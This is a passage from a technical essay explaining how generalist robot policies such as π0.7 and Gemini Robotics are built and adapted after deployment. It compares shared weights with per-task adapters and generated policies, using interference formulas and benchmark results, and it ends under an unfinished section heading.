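# Why generalist robot policies are hard to modify and interpret after deployment

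## How a generalist robot policy works and how it is changed after deployment

A generalist robot policy is a single neural network that controls a robot on many different tasks. A policy is the rule that picks the robot's next action from its current sensor readings, and engineers used to build a separate one for each task. A generalist policy takes camera images, joint positions and an instruction in ordinary language that specifies the task, and it outputs motor commands. Roboticists call such a policy end-to-end because there is no hand-designed stage between the images and the commands.

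The network's computation depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Every task uses the same weights, which makes the policy hard to correct. A firm that retrains its robot to stop dropping cups may also change how the robot folds towels, and it will get no error message when this happens. Roboticists have proposed using a separate policy for each task, carefully updating one shared policy, leaving the trained weights alone, or editing them precisely. Comparing these proposals requires some knowledge of how the policy turns an instruction into movement and who changes the network after deployment.

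### From an instruction to a movement

Most current systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are generalist policies built on a network pretrained on images and text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. In one example, Google's system sent RT-2 a camera image and asked what action the robot should take to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph was on the counter. RT-2 returned a string of numbers giving a target position for the gripper, three angles, and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, and the system asked the same question again with a new image. One task could take dozens of rounds.

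Newer models keep the loop and run it faster. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes the model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. The description is detailed enough to follow a single instruction through the model. Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put the cup in the sink.

The robot has a camera at the front and one on each wrist. The backbone, the larger of the network's two main parts, takes the current image from each camera and up to six earlier frames from each, spaced a second apart. It has about four billion weights and began as Gemma3, a Google model for images and text. It also takes the robot's joint positions and a text prompt. Besides the task, the prompt can name the current subtask ("pick up the cup"), a speed, a quality score from one to five, and whether the episode contains mistakes. Ai and colleagues included these labels because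 they trained the model on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones. At run time they always ask for quality five and no mistakes.

As the backbone processes all this, it produces activations, the intermediate values of its computation. The action expert, a smaller part with 860 million weights, uses these activations to refine random numbers, in five rounds, into 50 successive motor commands, called an action chunk. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before the network supplies a new chunk based on new images, so a fifteen-second task takes between 30 and 50 chunks.

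A simple, standard controller below the network pushes each joint towards its commanded position and damps the motion. Above the network, π0.7 can use a high-level policy that writes the subtask line and an image generator that draws pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A person can inspect part of the system by reading the subtask line while the robot works, but the line leaves out most of what matters for the motion. For example, Ai and colleagues point out that an instruction to open the fridge door does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

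### One set of weights for every task

In symbols, the policy is

πθ(a | o, ℓ)

which gives the probability of an action a (here a whole chunk), given an observation o and an instruction ℓ. The letter θ stands for the weights. There is one θ, whatever the instruction.

Training sets θ mainly by behaviour cloning, that is, by imitation. A human operator steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system records what the cameras picked up and what the operator did. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training drives down. For N recorded moments it is

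L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log πθ(aᵢ | oᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the actions the operator took. For an action expert like π0.7's, this probability cannot be calculated directly, so Ai and colleagues optimise an approximation to it. The loss sums over moments from cup tasks, towel tasks and everything else in the data, and every term affects the same θ.

The network has no separate module for each task. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale et al., 2025) defines a task by a range of starting situations, an instruction and a test of success, none of which is part of the policy. Changing "sink" to "dishwasher" in the prompt makes the same five billion weights produce a different motion. Some weights may well matter more for cups than for towels, but nobody assigned them that role or labeled them.

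### What the older design made easy

Classical robot software divides the work into stages. A perception stage turns camera images into a description of the scene, such as a cup at certain coordinates with its handle to the left and a tap above the sink. A planning stage computes a path for the arm that avoids the tap. A control stage turns the path into motor signals. An engineer can print out and check what each stage passes to the next.

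Suppose the robot keeps knocking the cup against the tap. The engineer checks the log to see where the perception stage placed the tap. If the position is right, the fault is in a later stage, perhaps a planner that allows too little clearance, and the engineer can raise the clearance from two centimetres to four without changing the perception stage. Changes can still have side effects. A new object detector, for example, can disrupt every task that relies on it, but the engineer can run the old and new detectors on the same images and compare the lists of objects they produce.

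Lee describes an intermediate design from Google called PaLM-E, a March 2023 model that ran in a data centre and wrote short English commands such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model on the robot translated these commands into motion. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to control the robot directly. This eliminated the English commands, which an engineer could have read to find out which of the two models had gone wrong.

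In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) writes that these policies are so opaque that it is very hard to work out why one succeeds or fails. This makes it hard to debug the policy or decide which training data to fix. Agia also finds that the policies are sensitive to lighting, object shape and the wording of instructions, and that they can fail in ways designers may be unable to foresee.

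Engineers accept this because the end-to-end design does things that pipelines did badly or not at all. A pipeline passes on only what its designers thought to represent, and a short list of coordinates can't describe a crumpled towel or a half-open plastic bag. Ultra, a company whose robots pack online orders, says in a section it wrote for Physical Intelligence (2026) that traditional automation had long been unable to handle the variety of items and soft packaging. Ultra has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the alternative, but its robots pack real orders in customers' warehouses, and one ran a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

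The other gain is transfer. RT-2's robot data contained nothing about Taylor Swift. The model had learned to match her name to her face from internet data, and training linked that knowledge to a movement. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry, about as well as expert human operators did on their first tries with that robot. With a classical pipeline, an engineer would have had to design that skill for the new arms. Both gains come from letting many tasks and data sources shape the same weights, which also makes it hard to correct one behavior without affecting others.

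### Where these robots work

By late 2026, generalist policies are in use outside the laboratory, though not yet in large numbers and often under supervision. Physical Intelligence lists the most varied sites. In February 2026 it described π0.6, an earlier model in the same series, folding clothes on Weave's robots in a San Francisco laundromat and packing orders on Ultra's robots across the United States. In October it opened a service that lets other firms adapt its models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) names more than a dozen users, including Actor, whose wheel loader fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab.

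Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as the company's most capable VLA. In the best-known trial, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in assembly order, with 96% success. They worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Another model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The trial is a proof of concept, and Google disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the pace of the line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

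Figure 03, a humanoid robot made by the Californian company Figure, began sorting parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in the summer of 2026 (Darth Sahara, *BMW запустила гуманоидных роботов Figure 03 в производстве*, 2026). Homes are harder for robots than factories. In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 network in 30 homes that were new to the robots, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that wasn't pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026).

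Helix 2.5 departs from the pattern described so far in two ways. Figure trained it on those recordings from random weights instead of building on an image-and-text model, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure also made a separate policy for each of the three chores from a common base, as a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), explains. Similarly, Physical Intelligence's partners Weave and Ultra each ran a version of π0.6 with further training for their own work. Customers who refer to "the generalist model" are therefore often using an adapted copy of one.

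### How a deployed policy changes

The base policy is the policy as its maker delivers it. People commonly change it in response to new demonstrations, human corrections during a run, rewards for good attempts, or a new version from the maker.

When a deployed robot fails at a task, the usual remedy is for an operator to demonstrate the task by remote control and for an engineer to fine-tune the base policy. Fine-tuning means further training on a small amount of new data, usually with the same behaviour-cloning loss. Yadav and colleagues describe common practice as using fewer than 100 demonstrations or a few hours of recording. Physical Intelligence now sells this procedure as a service. The customer uploads data, starts the fine-tuning on machines that the company manages, tests the result on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a start-up that builds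 two-armed robots, spent four days repeating this process and produced a model that smooths the edges of spacers used to assemble the robot itself. With this service, the robot usually sends images to a server and receives commands, so the customer can watch the robot's behaviour but does not have the model's weights.

When the new data contain only cups, the loss measures only how the policy handles cups, so it doesn't penalise changes to towel folding. Engineers have two common ways of restraining the update.

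Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts its form. The engineer freezes a weight matrix W and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, together they have about 65,000 numbers to train, under 2% as many. This saves memory, and removing BA restores the base policy exactly. But even a small addition can affect other tasks. Unless the engineer arranges to switch BA on only for some instructions, the policy uses W′ for the towel task as well as the cup task.

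Replay instead changes the training data. The engineer mixes some recordings from old tasks into training on the new one, so the loss again contains terms about towels. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, stored between 10 and 1,000 recorded moments per old task, or roughly 0.2% to 20% of each task's data, and reused the same moments throughout. Replay requires access to the old data, however. Makers often keep their pretraining data private, as Yadav and colleagues note, and a customer can replay only what it recorded itself.

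Human corrections supply a different kind of data. When a robot at one of Ultra's sites gets stuck, a remote team takes over and finishes the order, and the recording shows how to get out of that difficulty. Ultra uses these recordings to improve the next version of the model. Ai and colleagues likewise trained π0.7 on human interventions from earlier runs. Ordinary demonstrations tend to show a task going well, while an intervention starts from a problem the policy itself caused. A policy trained on smooth demonstrations has the least relevant data for these situations. The intervention finishes the order right away, but the policy usually changes later, because its weights are not updated until someone trains on the recording.

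Training with rewards requires a way to score the result, but no human has to demonstrate the movement. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current policy attempts the task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more probable. The updated policy then makes the next batch of attempts. In its simplest form, the loss is close to the cloning loss, but it uses the robot's own actions instead of the operator's and weights each term by the score. Because the data come from the policy's own attempts, it learns only from actions it already takes with some probability. Other reward-based methods also train on stored attempts from older policies or from people. Physical Intelligence introduced a reward-based method called π∗0.6 in November 2025 to raise its policies' success rate and speed on real tasks. Recordings from that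 training were later used as demonstrations to train π0.7.

A new version from the maker is the largest change, because it can replace every weight at once. Weave reports that its robots worked on their own for a larger share of the time with π0.6 than with π0.5. When Physical Intelligence also added Weave's data to the pretraining, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by half. Ultra saw a higher success rate, and it packed more items per hour once its data was added too. Each comparison covers only the one job that the customer does, so a user with twenty jobs on one robot would want a comparison for each. New versions also come at short intervals, and Physical Intelligence names its ability to update the underlying models rapidly as an advantage of the service.

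Whichever method it uses, the firm with the dropped cups wants a local change, one that alters only the intended behaviour. In the notation above, πθ(a | o, ℓ) should stay the same for every pair of observation and instruction outside the cup problem. Interference is any change in behaviour on one task caused by an update meant for another, and it can improve performance. Forgetting is interference that lowers success on a task the policy could do before. None of the training methods described here guarantees a local change. Replay comes closest to aiming at one, but it covers only the tasks whose data someone kept.

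### LIBERO and DROID

Much of the evidence on interference comes from two test beds, one simulated and one physical.

LIBERO is a simulator of a robot arm handling household objects, with 130 tasks such as putting a pot on a stove or two mugs on plates. The tasks form five suites. Spatial, Object and Goal have ten tasks each and mainly vary the layout, the objects and the goal, respectively. LIBERO-10 has ten longer tasks, and LIBERO-90 has the remaining ninety. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations. Researchers who study forgetting typically teach a policy the ten tasks of a suite one after another and retest it on earlier tasks along the way. LIBERO suits this because it can restore a starting position exactly and check success automatically, so running thousands of attempts takes little effort.

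The demonstrations for a LIBERO task also differ only slightly in where the objects start, so Yadav and colleagues had to move objects, add clutter and change backgrounds to find out whether a policy had learned more than the recorded scene. A robot in a laundromat encounters this kind of variation during normal work.

DROID is both a standard hardware setup and a public dataset that many laboratories recorded with it. The setup has a Franka arm with seven joints, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the workspace. Yadav and colleagues used this setup to teach a generalist policy to wipe a whiteboard, from about 50 demonstrations, and to put dishes in a drying rack, from about 100. They recorded the demonstrations for each task in a single setting, then tested the task with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and camera positions. Trials on such an arm are slow because someone has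 to put the dishes back after every attempt, and no two attempts start from exactly the same arrangement.

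## The case for giving each task its own policy

The surest way to change how a robot handles cups without affecting how it folds towels is to keep the two tasks from sharing any trainable weights. Otherwise, a training step meant for one task can also change the other. An engineer can give each task its own network, as Figure did for its three household chores, or freeze one network and add a small set of trainable weights for each task.

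### Why a correction spreads

Let θ stand for the weights, as before, and let L_A be the loss on task A. The gradient g_A is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which L_A rises when that weight increases. A training step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η g_A

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Task B doesn't appear in this formula, but B runs on the same weights, so its loss L_B changes as well. A second-order Taylor expansion of L_B around the old weights gives the approximate change:

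ΔL_B ≈ −η g_A·g_B + ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A

In the first term, g_B is the gradient of B's loss, and the dot product g_A·g_B multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. In the second, H_B is the Hessian of B's loss, a table with a row and a column for every weight that shows how fast g_B changes as the weights change. The product g_Aᵀ H_B g_A is a single number that is large when B's loss curves sharply in the direction of A's step.

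The first term can be positive or negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer as a positive dot product, where training on A also improves B. It reserves the word "interference" for a negative dot product, where training on A makes B worse.

If the policy already does B correctly, B's loss is at a minimum, so g_B is zero and the first term vanishes. The second term can't be negative, because the curvature at a minimum can't be negative, so to this approximation the step either leaves B's loss unchanged or raises it. Deployed robots are often in this position, because their owners ask for corrections to the tasks that fail and are satisfied with the rest.

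A policy with two weights can show the effect. Both weights start at 1, and the policy multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. Task A has the input (1, 0.5), so the policy outputs 1.5, but the user wants 1.0, which makes the error e = 0.5. Task B has the input (0.5, 1), and the policy correctly outputs 1.5. With the squared error ½e² as the loss, the gradient on task A is the error times the input, or (0.5, 0.25). One gradient step with learning rate η = 0.8 subtracts (0.4, 0.2) from the weights and leaves them at (0.6, 0.8).

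| Input | Correct output | Output before the step | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Task B: (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| A third input: (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy's output for task A is now correct. Its output for task B has dropped to 1.1, although the update did not train on B, and B's loss has risen from zero to ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. The formula gives the same loss. B's gradient was zero, so only the second term contributes, and it equals ½ × 0.8² × 0.5² = 0.08, where 0.5 is the dot product of g_A with B's input.

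The output for the third input doesn't change because that input is at right angles to A's input (their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0). Moving the weights along A's input, as the step did, doesn't affect the output for any input at right angles to it. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) applies the same fact to a whole layer of a network, pointing out that the layer's output on an old task stays the same if the weight change ΔW gives zero when multiplied by that task's inputs.

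The overlap between A and B could also have helped. If the correct output for B had been 1.1, the same step would have fixed both tasks.

Training a real network takes thousands of steps, and the weights move much further. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) apply the expansion to Δw, the total movement of the weights while the network learns a second task. They estimate the forgetting of the first task as ½ΔwᵀHΔw, where H is the first task's Hessian. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) starts from the same quadratic term.

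The formula explains why a correction can spread, but it doesn't establish how far. Mirzadeh and colleagues caution that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad over long distances in a nonlinear network, although they argue that very large networks tend to behave well near a minimum. They also point out that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a network with billions of weights has far more room than the two-weight example to learn A without disturbing B. On one digit-recognition benchmark, they reduced their measure of forgetting from 19.4 to 1.6 by changing only settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

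With separate weights, the engineer doesn't need the approximation. If task B's policy doesn't use the weights being changed, L_B stays the same no matter how many steps the engineer takes. In the example, the engineer would keep the weights (1, 1), store the correction (−0.4, −0.2) separately, and add it only when the robot does task A. Task B's output would stay at 1.5. Unlike replay, separation requires no old data. It also saves testing, because correcting the cup policy leaves the towel policy's weights unchanged.

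### A policy that changes only when its user wants

In *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models of Robot Behavior* (July 2024), Sheidlower, Aronson and Short apply this reasoning to people who teach their robots through feedback. They write that with a generalist policy, teaching the robot one task may change its behaviour in unrelated tasks, and an update from the developer may change a task the user had already adjusted. They think both problems make it harder for users to learn what to expect from the robot, and studies of users provide separate evidence on this point. They add that a robot that suddenly acts differently near people is a physical hazard, unlike a chatbot.

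Diffusion for Policy Parameters (DPP) is a proposed remedy that keeps a large general model but has it output the weights of a small policy instead of robot actions. The small policy then controls the robot on its own. The user asks for a task, the model generates a policy for it, and the user can keep correcting that policy. No other task depends on the policy's weights, and a new version of the large model doesn't change them.

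The large model is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. To build one, researchers first train many small policies. They then add random noise to the policies' weights and train a network to remove the noise, given a sentence that describes the task. With a new task description, the trained network can turn random numbers into a usable set of weights, step by step.

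Sheidlower and colleagues tried this in Minigrid, a collection of simple games in which an agent moves around a grid. They took three games on a 5 × 5 grid (fetching an object, going to a door and going to an object) and treated each specific goal as a task, which gave 84 tasks. For each task, they trained an agent by reinforcement learning until its average return passed 0.98. Returns in these games run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the agent finishes sooner. They then trained about 1,000 small policies per task to imitate that agent and dropped the tasks on which the imitators failed to reach 0.85. This left 64 tasks and about 74,000 policies, each with roughly 2,600 weights, compared with five billion in π0.7.

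They ran every kind of policy ten times on each of the 64 tasks:

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| One generated policy | 0.766 |
| Most common action among 4 generated policies | 0.816 |
| Most common action among 8 | 0.878 |
| Most common action among 16 | 0.886 |
| Random actions | 0.198 |
| Mean of the training policies' weights | 0.189 |
| Median of the training policies' weights | 0.205 |
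| Mode of the training policies' weights | 0.125 |

Averaging the weights of a thousand good policies produced a policy no better than random action, so the diffusion model must have learned more than the average. A single generated policy still performed worse than the policies the model learned from. A vote among 16 generated policies matched their performance, but a user who wants to correct the robot would then have 16 networks to correct.

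This is a narrow proof of concept. Sheidlower and colleagues tested the generator only on the 64 tasks that had supplied its training policies, and storing one policy per task would have worked about as well. They used no real robot, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the method scales. Most importantly, they argued that feedback on one task can change a generalist policy's behavior on another, but they never measured this by correcting such a policy on one task and retesting it on the others. The paper states the problem clearly, but evidence about its size has to come from elsewhere.

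### Networks that write policies

Sheidlower and colleagues believed theirs was the first generative method for creating policies directly as weights. In *Policy Network Diffusion*, Liu and Ye (2026) make a similar claim about work they did at Tencent in 2024 and posted in November 2026. Their single diffusion model produced weights for up to 20 Atari games and ten control problems, and the resulting policies performed about as well as the agents that supplied the training data. For the Atari games, they mostly generated only the layer that chooses the action. In *Latent Weight Diffusion*, Hegde, Das and colleagues (2024) generated robot policies, mainly to save computation.

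Later systems mostly use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. *HyperVLA* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypernetwork the instruction and the first camera image of an episode. The hypernetwork outputs a policy of about 100,000 weights, which runs until the episode ends. After fine-tuning on four LIBERO suites, HyperVLA succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 77% for OpenVLA, an earlier VLA with 7.6 billion weights. Each step took 4 milliseconds with HyperVLA and 482 with OpenVLA. Xiong and colleagues tested HyperVLA only in simulation.

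HyperVLA only partly isolates tasks from one another. Every generated policy uses the same image encoder, which has 86 million weights, and training that encoder for one task could affect all the policies. The hypernetwork also generates a new policy for each episode, so a user's correction would be lost in the next episode unless the robot stored the corrected policy and used it instead.

*DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Sheidlower and colleagues had in mind. Its hypernetwork takes only the instruction as input and generates a policy that never receives the instruction. Ren, Zhou and colleagues teach a new task from a few demonstrations by freezing the hypernetwork and training only the generated policy, which has about 740,000 weights.

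DISC also gives a reason to separate tasks even if the policy is never updated. Two tasks that share a policy can interfere with each other from the start if they take place in similar scenes. When Ren, Zhou and colleagues told a fine-tuned π0.5 to turn on a stove and put a frying pan on it, it often placed the pan without turning on the stove, which is a different task in the same kitchen. π0.5 succeeded in 30% and 60% of trials in two such kitchens, while DISC succeeded in 92% and 96%. Across all 90 LIBERO-90 tasks, their success rates were nearly equal, at 95.7% for π0.5 and 94.3% for DISC.

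Ren, Zhou and colleagues then tested DISC on a real robot against Octo, a generalist policy of the usual kind that they trained on the same data. Three kinds of fruit and three containers were always on the table, so only the instruction specified which fruit should go where. Over the nine combinations, DISC succeeded in 86.4% of trials and Octo in 78.5%. Octo did better on three of the nine, including the green apple and the large red bowl, where DISC succeeded in only 53% of trials. DISC was also weak at precise placement in simulation, scoring between 46% and 56% on some book-shelving tasks where π0.5 scored between 75% and 95%. The researchers attributed this to the small size of the generated policy. *TeNet* (2026) describes another system that turns text into compact policies.

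### One adapter per task

Engineers can keep tasks apart without a generator by storing a separate low-rank update for each task, of the kind they already use for fine-tuning. The robot runs with W + B₁A₁ for cups and W + B₂A₂ for towels, where W is the frozen base and each product BA is an adapter trained on one task. This also addresses the most obvious practical objection, which is storage. At two bytes per weight, 20 full copies of a five-billion-weight policy take up 200 gigabytes. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds small modules to a frozen VLA of about 200 million weights and reports growth of only about 2% per task. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the storage trade-off for a single robot by varying the rank of the adapters.

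The best evidence that separate adapters are also good at their tasks comes from Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026). *Train Together or Merge Later?* tested GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, on 18 tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as opening a drawer or turning off a stove. Separate adapters, each trained on 50 demonstrations of one task, succeeded in 65.6% of trials on average, compared with 58.1% for a single policy trained on all 18 tasks together. The adapters did better than the single policy on 12 tasks, equally well on two and worse on four.

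Reinforcement learning widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues gave both the separate adapters and the joint policy about 600 steps in total. The adapters' success rate rose to 76.2% and the joint policy's only to 60.7%, and the adapters were now ahead on all 18 tasks. On setting up a coffee mug, the adapter improved from 50% to 76%, while the joint policy fell from 50% to 40%. We would expect this if tasks compete for the same weights, but the experiment only compares success rates and doesn't identify the cause. It also covers only 18 tasks and one model.

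Without a way to generalise from similar tasks, an engineer has to collect demonstrations for each new adapter. *Robotic Policy Adaptation via Weight-Space Meta-Learning* (Bianchi, Yousefi et al., 2026) introduces WIZARD, a system meant to avoid this. It takes an instruction and a short video of the task and generates an adapter for a frozen π0.5 in one pass. On the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, none of which it had seen in training, WIZARD's adapters succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 19% for a π0.5 fine-tuned on the same training suites and 97% for adapters trained on the Spatial tasks themselves. On a real arm, with 30 trials per task, success rose from 27% to 53% for picking up a banana and from 30% to 63% for a cup, but only from 10% to 17% for a marker.

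### Libraries of skills

A policy can also cover only part of a task. Pouring water and sorting parts both involve reaching and grasping, and an engineer can build a separate module for each such skill and combine them as needed. *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARE, a system built this way. A language model reads the instruction once and turns it into a list of skills with their targets. The skills use classical perception, motion planning and feedback control, with no learned action policy.

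SHARE began with sorting, which used skills to approach, track, pick and place objects. Serving water then required one new skill, pouring, and the old ones stayed the same. Plug insertion and flipping a package also required one new skill each. In 30 trials per task on a real arm, SHARE succeeded 80% of the time at pouring, 83% at insertion and 77% at flipping. In sorting, it put 93% of the objects in the right container but got all ten right in only 16 of 30 trials, which is about what a 7% error rate per object compounds to over ten objects. The paper also says that reuse cuts the set-up time for new tasks by 40% to 80%, but it calls these figures illustrative, and they don't appear to be measurements.

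Adding a skill to such a library leaves the others alone, but changing a skill affects every task that uses it. All four tasks use SHARE's skill for approaching an object, so an engineer who slows it down to protect a plug will also slow down the pouring. The library separates skills rather than tasks, so editing a shared skill brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. The advantage over a shared network is that the engineer can look up which tasks call the skill and retest those.

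Using separate policies also requires deciding what counts as a skill. In *Uni-Skill* (2026), a planner checks whether the existing skills are enough for a task and describes new ones if they aren't. *Video2Skill* (2026) gives reason to doubt that current models do this well. When models watched a series of videos and kept a library of the skills in them, some filed different skills under one name and others entered the same skill several times. Training improved the grouping, but the trained models rarely added new skills.

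### What separate policies don't learn from each other

The most serious objection to separate policies is that tasks stop helping each other. Riemer and colleagues point out that sharing more weights raises the potential for both transfer and interference, while sharing fewer lowers both. Experiments with fully isolated weights showed no forgetting of earlier tasks, but also no improvement in them. Generalist policies exist because pooling data from many tasks works, so a proposal to split them up needs to address this loss of transfer.

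A new adapter benefits from everything in the frozen base and can also build on earlier adapters. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) describes a system that gives each new task its own low-rank module and lets that module draw on the earlier ones. On a sequence of 12 simulated tasks, every task after the first took less practice than with a policy trained from scratch. In an assembly task, this system succeeded by reusing earlier skills, while most of the competing methods failed. A policy trained from scratch is a weak baseline for anyone who already has a pretrained VLA, but the result does show that new modules can use old ones that are kept fixed.

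Some of the shared knowledge may be stored in a few modules. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) describes a system that mixes adapters from a growing library. On later tasks, the system still used the adapter that its action head had learned on the first task heavily, and it made little use of the adapters added to the action head afterward.

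All of this transfer goes from old tasks to new ones. Learning a new task can't improve an old policy without changing it, which would break the guarantee. If 20 separate policies all close the gripper too early, someone has to correct each one. That is tolerable for a robot with three chores, but it may not be for one that is supposed to do whatever its owner asks.

### Choosing which policy runs

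A shared policy takes the instruction as an input, but a set of separate policies needs a selector to choose which one to run. The choice is trivial if the user presses a button marked "towels". It is harder if the user gives an instruction that nobody anticipated, or if two tasks involve the same objects in the same place.

CLARE chooses an adapter without needing a task label. For each task, Römer and colleagues train small networks to compress and then reconstruct the values inside the VLA as it performs that task. At run time, all of these networks reconstruct the current values, and the robot uses the adapter that belongs to the one with the smallest error. After learning the ten tasks of LIBERO-10 in sequence, the policy had lost an average of 1.9 percentage points on earlier tasks. On the other two suites they tested, it lost less than one point. Since the old adapters stay frozen,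 the most likely explanations for these small losses are wrong choices of adapter and ordinary variation between trials.

The selector can reintroduce interference. Römer and colleagues describe a case in which the robot returns to an old task, the selector picks an adapter added later, and the layers after it receive values that did not occur in their training. The robot can then behave unpredictably and fail, even though the old adapter is unchanged. They prevent one version of this by training an additional reconstruction network in every layer for each new task, even where they add no adapter. An engineer who adds a twenty-first policy should still check that the selector, whatever its design, picks the first 20 for their own tasks.

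Zhang and colleagues measured how much the success rate drops when a system has to choose the adapter itself. Their system, PolicyWeave, compares the instruction and the first camera images with each adapter and uses the best match, or a blend of several if the match is uncertain. It succeeded 64.7% of the time, against 65.6% when the right adapter was given in advance. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 74.1% and 76.2%. Blending all 18 adapters into one permanent set of weights did worse, with success rates between 49.6% and 58.9% before reinforcement learning, depending on the method. Automatic selection therefore lowers the success rate only slightly, at least when some adapter in the collection fits the task. Zhang and colleagues didn't consider requests outside the collection, where a generalist policy would at least attempt something.

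### Tasks that combine skills

If a robot has one policy for washing cups and another for drying them, it must run both in sequence to produce clean, dry cups. Each policy learned from demonstrations with particular starting conditions, so the cup may not be where the second policy expects it. WIZARD's adapters sometimes completed parts of the two-stage tasks in LIBERO-10 but never a full task. Bianchi and colleagues attribute these failures more to the sequencing than to the individual skills.

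An engineer can avoid the problem by treating the whole sequence as one task. Zhang and colleagues did this with LIBERO-10, training one adapter for each long task. The adapters succeeded in 80.8% of trials when the right one was given and in 75.4% when PolicyWeave chose it. But the policy for "wash and dry" then has its own way of gripping a cup, so correcting the grip in "wash" doesn't correct it in "wash and dry".

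The alternative is a planner that calls one policy after another. SHARE and the system in *FLARE* (2026) both work this way. In *FLARE*, a model that reads images and text switches between an adapter for the main task and one that resets the scene after a failure. Engineers can read the planner's list of steps, which restores some of what they liked about the older pipelines.

A shared network can do the same thing, however. *InSight* (2026) describes a VLA that carries out short named movements on command and learns new ones through retraining. It completed a task made of 14 such movements in 80% of trials, and in tests it performed its original skills as well as before. If results like this hold up on larger sets of tasks, they weaken the case for separate policies, since the robot combined skills within a single set of weights.

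### Improvements that never arrive

A stand-alone policy that a user generated or trained a year ago doesn't benefit from a better base model, such as the one that reduced missed grasps on Weave's robots. Sheidlower and colleagues count this as an advantage because the policy doesn't get unwanted updates either, but someone whose robot keeps dropping cups may want the improvements.

Adapters don't solve the problem, because an adapter is a difference from one particular set of weights. In the two-weight example, the correction (−0.4, −0.2) fixes task A on the base (1, 1). Suppose the maker notices the same fault and ships a new base, (0.6, 0.8), which already does A correctly. If the old adapter is still attached, it applies the same correction a second time, so the weights become (0.2, 0.6) and the output on A is 0.5 instead of the 1.0 the user wants.

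Even when the base model stays the same, adapters depend closely on the parts of the network around them. Zhang and colleagues trained two collections of adapters from the same starting point. In the first, training on each task could also adjust the parts of the network that translate between internal values and physical actions, while in the second those parts stayed fixed. The adapters did about equally well on their own, at 64.1% in the first collection and 65.6% in the second. When four standard methods were used to blend each collection into a single policy, the first averaged 17.0% and the second 52.8%.

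A user of separate policies can stay on the old base model for as long as it runs, or move to the new one and retrain every adapter. Retraining is feasible for a firm that kept its demonstrations, and the firm can move one task at a time, keeping each old policy until its replacement works reliably. During the changeover, it has to store and run both base models and test each retrained policy as if it were new. Updating a generalist policy changes all its tasks at once, whether or not the user is ready.

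## The case for one policy that every task improves

Companies that build shared policies see the link between tasks as an advantage, because one correction, such as closing the gripper a little later, could improve every task that involves grasping. *SOP* (2026), which describes a training system from the robot maker AGIBOT, argues that customers need one robot that can do many tasks and do each of them well. A household robot has to fold laundry, organise shelves and assemble furniture, each as reliably as an appliance made for that job. Isolating the tasks would protect what the robot already does well, but each task would then have to reach that standard mostly on its own data.

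### When a correction carries over

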